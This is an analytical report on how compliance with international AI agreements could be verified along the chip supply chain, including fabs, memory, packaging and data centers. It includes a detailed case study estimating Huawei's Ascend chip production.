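# Which stages of the AI supply chain can be observed, and by what means

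## The stages of the AI supply chain and the ways of observing them

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. Most proposals start with the hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the main reasons. Advanced AI requires large amounts of computing power, and the equipment that provides it is physical and therefore easier to monitor, has measurable capacity, and is made by few companies. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are much easier to copy.

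Such proposals centre on the AI chip, a processor specialised for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Huawei Ascend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests identifying AI chips by their large amount of fast memory and their circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in AI work. Before it is used, a chip passes through several factories and usually several countries, and an outsider's chance of observing it differs at each step.

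### From silicon wafer to training run

Production starts in a fabrication plant, or fab, which forms circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer yields many dies, the unpackaged pieces of silicon that do the computing. The most advanced fabs depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company, ASML, makes (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication, according to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI hardware. Most of the output is unrelated to AI. The four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12 percent of advanced dies in 2025, and makers of phone processors compete for the same wafers. Counting every wafer that leaves TSMC would therefore not show how many AI chips are being made.

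The next two stages, memory and packaging, are more informative on that point. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor die, and a modern AI chip cannot work at full speed without it. Its three suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Packaging then joins the dies and memory into one finished chip. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent. The four designers that took 12 percent of the dies took over 90 percent of the HBM, by value, and over 90 percent of the capacity of TSMC's main packaging process. Nearly everything that passes through these two stages therefore goes into an AI chip. Production also gives some advance notice of shipments. Epoch AI assumes in its models that a fab makes the dies 12 to 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging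 takes place about 8 weeks before.

Contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips. Nvidia's annual report names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), but many other firms supply parts or assemble systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calls this stage much harder to trace than chipmaking because it involves many components and extends to countries near the eventual data centers, such as Mexico. Finished servers cross borders and may change hands more than once before use.

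AI chips end up in data centers. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. A site has halls of racks, cooling equipment, backup generators, and usually a substation that connects it to the grid. Nobody has a complete list of these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Epoch AI's catalogue, which is weighted toward the largest AI sites, covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The supply chain therefore goes from one dominant packaging company and three memory makers to at least hundreds of sites.

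A running data center draws electricity day and night. The most important figure is its IT power, the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a site's total peak demand is 1.2 times its IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for all others.

Power alone does not determine computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the IT power of an installed H100 at 1,453 watts. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. By those figures, 100 megawatts of IT power could support about 69,000 H100-equivalents using H100s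 or about 121,000 using GB200 chips. An observer who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong chip could misestimate capacity by a factor of nearly two.

The last stage is computation. Training builds or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both. Rules about training tend to be based on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, and some laws and policies set a threshold of 10^26. A single H100 chip running at its peak rate would take about 1,600 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand would take about two months, and longer in practice because no real run keeps its chips at peak rate throughout.

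Few organisations work at this scale. Epoch AI tracks five large developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. But the company that trains a model often does not own the chips it uses. Cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

### Methods and the permission they need

Outsiders can observe this chain in several ways. Satellite imagery shows buildings and construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* states that identifying a data center's main outdoor features requires a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or better. Trade data, mostly customs records, show the movement of chips, servers and manufacturing equipment across borders. A surge of imports far beyond what a country's known facilities need would be suspicious.

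Company filings report revenue, which analysts can use to estimate the number of chips sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates how much of a designer's revenue comes from each AI chip and divides that by the chip's estimated average price. Both inputs are uncertain, so the chip count is too. Permits provide information about individual sites. An application for an air-quality permit, for example, may list every backup diesel generator and its capacity.

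In a teardown, engineers take a chip or device apart to find out who made its parts and by what process. Chip-based checks use functions inside the chip. Location verification estimates where a chip is, usually by timing its reply to a signed message from a server at a known location. Workload verification tries to determine what computation a group of chips has performed. In an inspection, people visit the site to count chips, compare serial numbers with a list, or install cameras and seals.

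*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups according to whose permission each requires. It also describes how a determined state might defeat the methods.

| Group | Methods | Ways to evade them |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means (little or no access needed) | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Building underground, releasing heat into a large body of water, siting the data center inside a power plant, using older or locally made chips, buying through shell companies |
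| Access-dependent methods | Inspections of data centers, chip fabs and AI developers | Hiding hardware, doctoring logs, moving the work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer |
| Hardware-dependent methods | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting of forbidden uses | Altering the chip or its firmware, faking its location, spreading training across many places |

"National technical means", a phrase from arms control treaties, refers to remote observation, which doesn't need permission from the party observed. Inspection is the clearest case of cooperative verification, which depends on that party's consent. Hardware rules are harder to classify because they need the agreement of the countries that make advanced chips, but a country that only buys chips may have little say in what the manufacturer builds into them. The rules also don't affect chips already in circulation,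 as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge.

Filings, permits and teardowns are not among the ten, but they belong with remote observation because none of them needs the consent of the party observed. Each has its own precondition. A teardown needs a specimen, and permits help only where officials publish them. Epoch AI finds that publication practice varies between local governments in the United States and still more between countries.

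### Four things an observer may establish

What an observer can learn from a method is a separate question from whose permission the method needs. An observer may want to establish that something exists, what it is, how much of it there is, or what someone uses it for. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for another.

A cooling tower in a satellite image is not enough to identify a data center, since Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one. Epoch AI therefore looks for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. An observer can then use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore roughly how much IT power it can support. Epoch AI believes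 that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Satellite photographs show the outside of a data center but not what it is used for. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they do not reveal how fast the fans are turning. A building where engineers are training a new model may look exactly like one that is serving a chatbot's customers. Photographs also do not show which company is using the building, and contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. Electricity records would be of limited help, because smelters, paper mills, chip fabs and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts.

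Other methods have different limits. A teardown can identify a chip beyond reasonable dispute, but one specimen doesn't show how many the factory made. Observers can estimate the total from revenue figures, but these don't show where the chips are. A location check shows where a single chip is, but not how many there are in total. To learn what a cluster of chips is doing, an observer will usually need a source inside the building: an inspector, a measuring device, a chip that keeps trustworthy logs, or an employee willing to talk.

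### Correctness and completeness

Under many proposed agreements, each party would first declare what it has. Observers would then check whether the declaration is true (correctness) and whether it includes everything it should (completeness). Nuclear inspectors have long made this distinction.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the completeness problem for computing power into two cases. A party might use declared chips for an undeclared purpose, or it might leave a whole cluster undeclared, either inside a known data center or somewhere else. Inspectors know where the declared chips are and can try to account for every hour of their use, but they don't know where to find an undeclared cluster.

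This is why completeness is much harder to verify than correctness. A declaration is a finite list, so inspectors can test it. If it puts 20,000 chips in a certain hall, they can visit the hall and look for a random sample of the serial numbers. But the claim that nothing else exists covers every other building in the country. One hidden cluster would refute it, while a search that finds nothing supports it only to the extent that the search would have found such a cluster. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, began by checking the correctness of states' reports. An article in its bulletin concluded that no one can deal effectively with completeness unless the state cooperates to a high degree.

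Larger data centers are much easier to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a data center with about 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The harder a facility is to recognise, the more innocent buildings there are to rule out. A state that wants to cheat can exploit this, because it has no reason to target the strong parts of a verification system. Baker and colleagues estimate that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the system's weakest part.

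*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers. If observers know how many chips the packaging plants have produced, they can subtract the number that owners have declared to get an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough version of this calculation with Epoch AI's figures. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

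Such a limit is only as accurate as the production count it is based on. A 5 percent error in a total of 20.2 million chips is about a million, enough for a hundred undeclared clusters of 10,000 each.

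## Chip fabrication and Huawei's Ascend processors

Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, designs the Ascend series of AI chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. US export controls bar TSMC from making advanced AI dies for Chinese firms, which leaves SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, as Huawei's natural supplier. Outsiders identified who made the dies by cutting chips open. Huawei doesn't disclose how many Ascends it sells, so outsiders can only estimate how many chips there are, and their figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000.

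### How a teardown identifies a factory

STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, at the laboratory of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Their report, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, is one of the more detailed public accounts of a teardown. Kirin chips come from the same Chinese fabs that Huawei would need for its Ascend processors.

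The engineers first open the package. In the Kirin 9030, a stack of memory sits on top of the processor, so they removed it to reach the die. Markings on the memory showed that it was made by Samsung in some phones and by CXMT, a Chinese company, in others. The engineers dated one CXMT package to the 45th week of 2025.

Then they photograph the bare die to see where each block of circuitry lies and how large it is. The 9030 has almost the same area as its predecessor, the 9020, but holds an extra processor core, more graphics units and larger caches. This suggested a denser manufacturing process but didn't show which one.

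To identify the process, the engineers cut thin slices through the die in two perpendicular directions and examine the edges with a transmission electron microscope. They measure the distances between repeated structures: the fins that carry current through each transistor, the gates that switch it on and off, and the layers of wiring above. They then compare these distances with those of known processes. The table gives some results for SMIC's newest process, N+3, beside its predecessor, N+2, and a comparable TSMC process, N6. Some of the comparison values are calculated from percentage differences that the engineers report.

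| Feature | Kirin 9030 (SMIC N+3) | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between gates | 57 nm | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 228 nm | 252 nm | 240 nm |
| Distance between wires, lowest layer | 32.5 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Distance between wires, next layer | 38 nm | 42 nm | 57 nm |

No single measurement would be enough to identify the process. The distance between gates matches TSMC's N6 exactly, and the cell height and the wiring are both needed to rule N6 out. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), from the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights, had made the same identification six months earlier. Before that, observers had been guessing at a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap to settle the matter. TechInsights has since reconstructed the full set of lithography masks, according to its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process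 Flow Analysis*.

STEEL Team and colleagues call the absolute numbers from their teardown approximate, because they measured features a few nanometres wide in a handful of cuts. One cut aimed at the graphics logic hit a neighbouring memory block instead, and the fin pattern made little sense until X-ray spectroscopy revealed the mistake. They also decline to say which kind of lithography machine printed any given layer. The line spacing shows whether a fab had to use double or quadruple patterning, techniques for producing lines finer than one exposure can print, but not the wavelength of the light. If a treaty restricted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, a teardown alone would therefore not reliably reveal that a fab had started using one.

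### What laboratories found in the Ascend chips

The Ascend 910B has one large compute die, and the 910C combines two. Early evidence seemed to show that SMIC made these dies. After a hobbyist published photographs of the 910B's die, the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* listed how it differed from the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made, and presented the new die as made by SMIC. Another Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, stated that the 910C "has nothing to do with TSMC".

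A photograph of a chip mostly shows the layout, which is the designer's work, so a new layout is no evidence of a new factory. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained a 910C and completed its first analyses, having examined a 910B the year before. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C, along with parts from two Korean memory makers. SemiAnalysis had already written, in an article quoted by TechPowerUp, that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired both the 910B and the 910C, and that every chip they examined contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bypassed the export controls by buying about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts the total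 at more than 2.9 million dies.

These results prove that TSMC made dies for the Ascend, but they are much weaker evidence that SMIC did not. Even if laboratories had opened ten randomly chosen chips and found TSMC dies in all of them, SMIC could still have supplied up to about a quarter of production, at 95 percent confidence. The actual evidence is weaker than that because laboratories take whatever specimens they can get.

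Analysts disagree about SMIC's share of Ascend die production. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. He relies on indirect evidence from Huawei's own roadmap, which shows the next chip, the Ascend 950, with less processing power than the 910C. That would be odd if Huawei already had a capable domestic supplier. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, but they expected a memory shortage to leave many of them unused.

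Even an exact sales figure wouldn't show how many of the dies in Huawei's Ascend chips came from SMIC. If Huawei had sold, say, 900,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, those chips would contain about 2.4 million compute dies, fewer than TSMC supplied. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, as Tom's Hardware reported, Huawei would have used about 3.2 million dies, and SMIC would have had to supply at least 300,000. SMIC could therefore have made anywhere from none to a large share of the dies in the chips sold by then, with the unused dies in storage.

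More recent evidence hasn't resolved who makes the current generation. The newest teardown of a Huawei processor examines another phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes how the reviewer Geekerwan used the teardown to explain Huawei's first design with stacked layers of logic. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, ran test programs on a working 950PR, one of two versions of the Ascend 950, and timed how long each core took to fetch data from the same series of addresses. The timings fell into two groups, which matched the chip's two dies. This method needs only access to a chip and doesn't destroy it, but it can't identify the fab. Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend far more on SMIC than the 910C did, and assigns its dies to the N+3 process.

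### Estimating how many chips Huawei makes

Analysts who want a total have to build it up from the factory's side:

*chips per year = wafers per year × share used for Ascend × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip*

Yield is the fraction of dies that work. The result also needs a deduction for chips that fail in packaging.

The number of wafers depends on the fab's machines, many of which are imported, so purchases of chipmaking tools appear in customs data and in the sellers' accounts. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on such equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought practically none. They estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these figures conservative.

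Tool imports are only a loose guide to output, though. Chinese companies have ordered years' worth of equipment in the months between the US announcing a control and Japan or the Netherlands adopting a matching one, so a machine imported one year may sit in storage until the next. Some tools arrive through third countries, and Huawei has a network of shell companies. ASML's NXT:1980 lithography machine, which China can still import, can make both 7 nm-class dies and ordinary chips, so its arrival doesn't reveal what the buyer plans to make. Patel and colleagues think that equipment diverted from more than $30 billion of imports may help to fill Huawei's fabs. Import data also omit machines from SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei set up, because they are made in China.

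Yield is even harder to observe, and it depends strongly on die size. If defects land at random on a wafer with density *D*, a die of area *A* has no defects with probability e^(−DA). Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* lists the 910B's die at 665 square millimetres and an earlier Kirin phone chip at about 107. Analysts at Mizuho Securities assumed a yield of around 30 percent for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). If that figure is the yield for the 665-square-millimetre die, it implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre, and the same process would yield about 82 percent for the phone chip.

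This is why the success of the Kirin 9030 is poor evidence about AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged that N+3 would not be viable for AI chips because large dies would have low yields. Huawei may have had the same worry. According to Epoch AI, it cut the area of each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. With the defect density above, the smaller area alone would raise the yield from 30 to 48 percent. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores, which they attribute partly to the small fraction of dies that meet the intended specification. Still, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make more than a million 950s in 2026. If that is right, Huawei has either reached better yields than TechInsights expected or accepted the cost of low yields.

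The remaining unknown is how much of its capacity SMIC gives to Huawei's AI chips rather than to phone processors. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 80 dies of the 910B's size. If SMIC used 5 percent of its 45,000 monthly wafers for Ascends, it would make about 2.2 million dies a year. At a yield of 30 percent, about 650,000 of them would work, enough for 325,000 910Cs, which use two dies each. With 10 percent of the wafers and a yield of 60 percent, SMIC would make enough working dies for 1.3 million 910Cs. Outsiders have no direct way to tell these two cases apart.

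The published estimates cover much of this range.

| Estimate | Published | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce, reported by McGuire | June 2025 | 200,000 | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, reported by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | none given |
| Mizuho Securities, reported by TechNode | May 2025 | 700,000 | none given |
| SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, without foreign HBM |
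| CFR (McGuire) | December 2025 | 400,000 (median case), 800,000 (high case) | 1 million (median case), 2 million (high case) |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates may differ partly because the sources count different things. Patel and colleagues include every finished Ascend, whoever made its dies. McGuire reports that the Commerce Department's figure was for chips that China would make. If officials left out chips with TSMC dies, both numbers could be correct, but McGuire's account doesn't make clear whether they did. Patel and colleagues treat the difference as a real disagreement. They consider the department's figure of 200,000 far too low, because SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity.

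McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that range looks like SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. Its figure for 2025 is 805,000. McGuire's two cases are assumptions rather than measurements. He chose the high one to test his argument that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia, and found that even in that case Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

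The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI figures for 2025, both about 800,000, are not independent observations, so their close match is weaker evidence than it seems. According to its methodology, Epoch AI synthesizes its Huawei sales figures from outside analysts' estimates. For Nvidia, it can start from audited revenue and check the result against totals the company has announced, but it has nothing comparable for Huawei.

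For 2026 the disagreement is mainly about memory. SemiAnalysis assumes that Huawei gets no more HBM from abroad, while Epoch AI also includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. Epoch AI's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which gives it some support, though less than a count of actual shipments would.

This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion that Huawei trails Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, and no plausible correction to the chip count would reverse that ranking. The uncertainty would matter much more for an agreement that capped production, because the difference between 200,000 and 800,000 chips is enough for sixty clusters of 10,000.

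### Fabs from above, and efforts known only from sources

Satellites can show that someone is building a fab. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* published images of three chip plants in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen, where construction had begun in 2022. The images showed where the plants were and how fast they had been built. The newspaper relied on people with knowledge of the project to identify who ran the plants and what they would make. These people said that Huawei operated one of the three and meant it to produce 7 nm-class processors, including Ascends. Patel and colleagues describe large new clean rooms under construction in Huawei's network, and cite reporting that the output of these fabs could exceed SMIC's in 2026. They say only that they believe Huawei owns the fabs.

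Satellite images show even less about what happens inside a finished fab. When SMIC moved from N+2 to N+3, it packed its lowest wires more tightly by repeating patterning steps on machines of the same general kind. Such a change need not alter the outside of the building, nor would a rise in yield from 30 to 60 percent, which would double the output of good dies. Images are therefore better suited to checking a ban on production than a cap on it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for the construction of new fabs and using satellite imagery together with electricity monitoring to confirm that closed fabs stay closed.

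Satellite images and trade data can miss some of the most important developments. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and could generate the right light, but had not yet produced a working chip. The report relied on people familiar with the project. From above, the site would have looked like any other industrial building, and import statistics don't cover a machine assembled inside the country. The government's target for working chips was 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI thinks China's efforts to make such machines probably won't succeed until after 2030.

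Knowledge can also spread between existing fabs. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. A plant that has made ordinary chips for years could begin making AI dies, so even a complete list of fabs would not show which ones make AI chips.

### Counting at the fab

Inspectors could replace many of these estimates with counts. Scher and Thiergart think it is comparatively easy to track new AI chips from the fab, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Those facilities also depend on scarce equipment. A verifier could register every EUV machine and follow it from ASML to a fab, and so have good reason to think that no unknown plant was using one. Scher and Thiergart believe this could probably prevent covert production for years, depending on how much of the chain the monitoring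 covers and whether other ways of producing chips become viable.

Inspectors would need to count chipmaking machines as well as AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches an inspection system for advanced fabs, adapted from nuclear inspections. Each fab would declare both. Inspectors would check the plant's design, look for undeclared machines, put instruments on the production line and continuously watch the gates for chips, tools and construction materials. Toolmakers would report their sales and buyers. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could pull samples midway through production, for example to confirm that the chips have any governance mechanisms an agreement requires.

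The count would have to include dies that fail. In the earlier example, SMIC used 5 percent of its wafers to print 2.2 million dies a year. If it declared a yield of 30 percent but achieved 50, it could divert more than 400,000 working dies without changing the number of wafers. Inspectors would have to track the wafers entering the plant and the rejected dies leaving it, and test some of the rejects. The definition of a reject could also cause disputes, since Huawei sells chips with some of their cores disabled.

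Even a correct count of dies is not enough if the fab doesn't know who its customer is. TSMC is the most concentrated point in the supply chain, yet it made nearly three million dies that ended up with Huawei, which it was not allowed to supply. An inspector who only counted dies would have recorded the right number but listed Sophgo as the customer. To catch the diversion, someone would have had to ask why Sophgo wanted so many large dies, or recognise the design as Huawei's. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that inspectors could check whether a fab makes only authorised designs, which is closer to what this case required.

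China's domestic industry is a more lasting problem for Scher and Thiergart's argument. SMIC has reached the density of TSMC's N6 without EUV machines, so even a complete register of those machines would miss its output. The older deep ultraviolet machines it uses are far more widespread and have many legitimate uses, so a register that included them would cover a large part of the ordinary chip industry. Huawei's own fabs, the transfer of SMIC's process to Hua Hong and the work on Chinese lithography all add sites in China that inspectors would need to enter, and China can refuse them access.

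This gap currently covers a small part of world production. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. An error in the Chinese figure might be acceptable if an agreement is meant to keep the leading developers within a very high limit on computing power, but not if it is meant to rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, because one year of Huawei's production would fill 88 of them.

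## Memory, packaging and the count of finished Ascend processors

Huawei can have millions of good dies in storage and still be unable to ship AI chips, because each die needs memory and a package that joins the two. Analysts therefore also estimate Huawei's output by dividing the total memory it could obtain by the amount in each chip.

### From die to finished chip

A processor can compute only as fast as data reaches it. Memory has improved more slowly than processors, so AI chips often sit idle waiting for data, as ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* describes. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait because each stack has a very wide connection to the processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that HBM accounts for about half of an AI chip's production cost.

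The connection consists of thousands of tiny wires, packed too densely for an ordinary circuit board. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers therefore set the compute dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon that carries only wiring. Making the stacks is also delicate, because the manufacturer has to thin each memory wafer to a few hundredths of a millimetre, run copper connections vertically through it and bond the layers together. A fault in final packaging can waste good dies and expensive memory.

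Outside China, the three large memory makers do their own stacking and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. In China, the largest memory maker, CXMT, produces the wafers, and Patel and colleagues report that two contract packaging firms, JCET and Tongfu, are building capacity to stack them. A smaller company, XMC, is also starting to make HBM. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength because chip companies have outsourced assembly to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. It expects memory to be the limit on Huawei's output through 2028.

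### Dividing the memory by the chips

The memory-based estimate has this form:

*finished chips = memory stacks × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip*

Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US export controls on them took full effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, so an Ascend 910C, with 128 gigabytes of memory, needs eight stacks, and a 910B, with 64, needs four.

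Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which contain about 6.1 million stacks. It assumes that one package in five fails, so Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks to make those chips. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

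The remainder is sensitive to the assumptions. Huawei could make 150,000 more 910Cs, rather than 280,000, if it received 70 percent of the stockpile, and 410,000 if it received 90 percent. Changing the packaging yield by ten points has the same effect. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s, so an error of 130,000 chips amounts to about ten clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

The total over several years is easier to bound than the output of any one year. If Huawei made fewer chips in 2025 than Epoch AI thinks, it has more memory left for 2026. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the whole stockpile is enough for about 1.04 million 910Cs, counting two 910Bs as one 910C. Patel and colleagues give 1.6 million for the same stockpile. That equals 13 million stacks divided by eight per 910C, which assumes no stacks are lost in packaging or sold to anyone else.

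The stockpile is only one of several sources of memory in Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 280,000 | The calculation above |
| 910C | Stockpile saved by using smuggled stacks in 2025 | 150,000 | Distributors' revenue and an assumed price |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | Forecast of wafer production |
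| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Distributors' revenue and an assumed price |
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | Press report of Huawei's plans |

Few of the inputs to the count are measured. Anyone with a chip can check how much memory it has, and the distributors publish their monthly revenue. But Huawei's share of the stockpile and its packaging yield are assumptions, and its past production is an estimate.

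Epoch AI's figure for domestic memory depends on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which it estimates at a tenth of CXMT's. It treats the forecasts as year-end rates and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. These two timing assumptions reduce its estimate of 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four.

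Reports from late 2026 suggest that 240,000 may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, writes that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, and that Huawei does not say where it gets the HBM it ships. CXMT has started making HBM3E, a recent generation, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. TrendForce cites reports that CXMT plans to expand production significantly in 2027, and that other Chinese chip designers are testing its memory. If CXMT has fallen behind the forecast, Huawei has either made fewer 950DTs or obtained more foreign memory than Epoch AI estimates. A teardown of several 950DTs could help show which.

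Prices are weak evidence of an HBM shortage. TrendForce cites a Reuters report that the price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 during 2026, which is consistent with a shortage. But the price of the 950PR, which probably has no HBM, rose by a larger percentage.

The 950PR is also the main gap in the method, since it accounts for half the chips in the 2026 estimate. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper memory that CXMT already makes in volume, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies to be HBM. If so, even a perfect count of the world's HBM would not show how many 950PRs could be made, and an agreement that defined AI chips by their HBM would miss them. The chip has as much memory as a 910C but half the bandwidth, so it is better suited to processing a user's prompt, the first stage of inference,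 than to generating an answer, the second.

Applying the same method to 2028, Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce just under a million H100-equivalents that year, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In a deliberately extreme scenario, Epoch AI supposes that Huawei also smuggles in ten times as much usable HBM as its entire domestic supply. Huawei's output would then rise to roughly 11 million H100-equivalents, still about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and SMIC and the packaging firms would have to handle eleven times as many chips, so the result is better read as a ceiling than as a forecast.

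### Foreign memory in Ascend chips

Bloomberg reported that the Korean memory TechInsights found in the 910C was an older generation of HBM. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* identifies it as HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix. This fits the stockpile account, since most of the stockpile was Samsung HBM2E.

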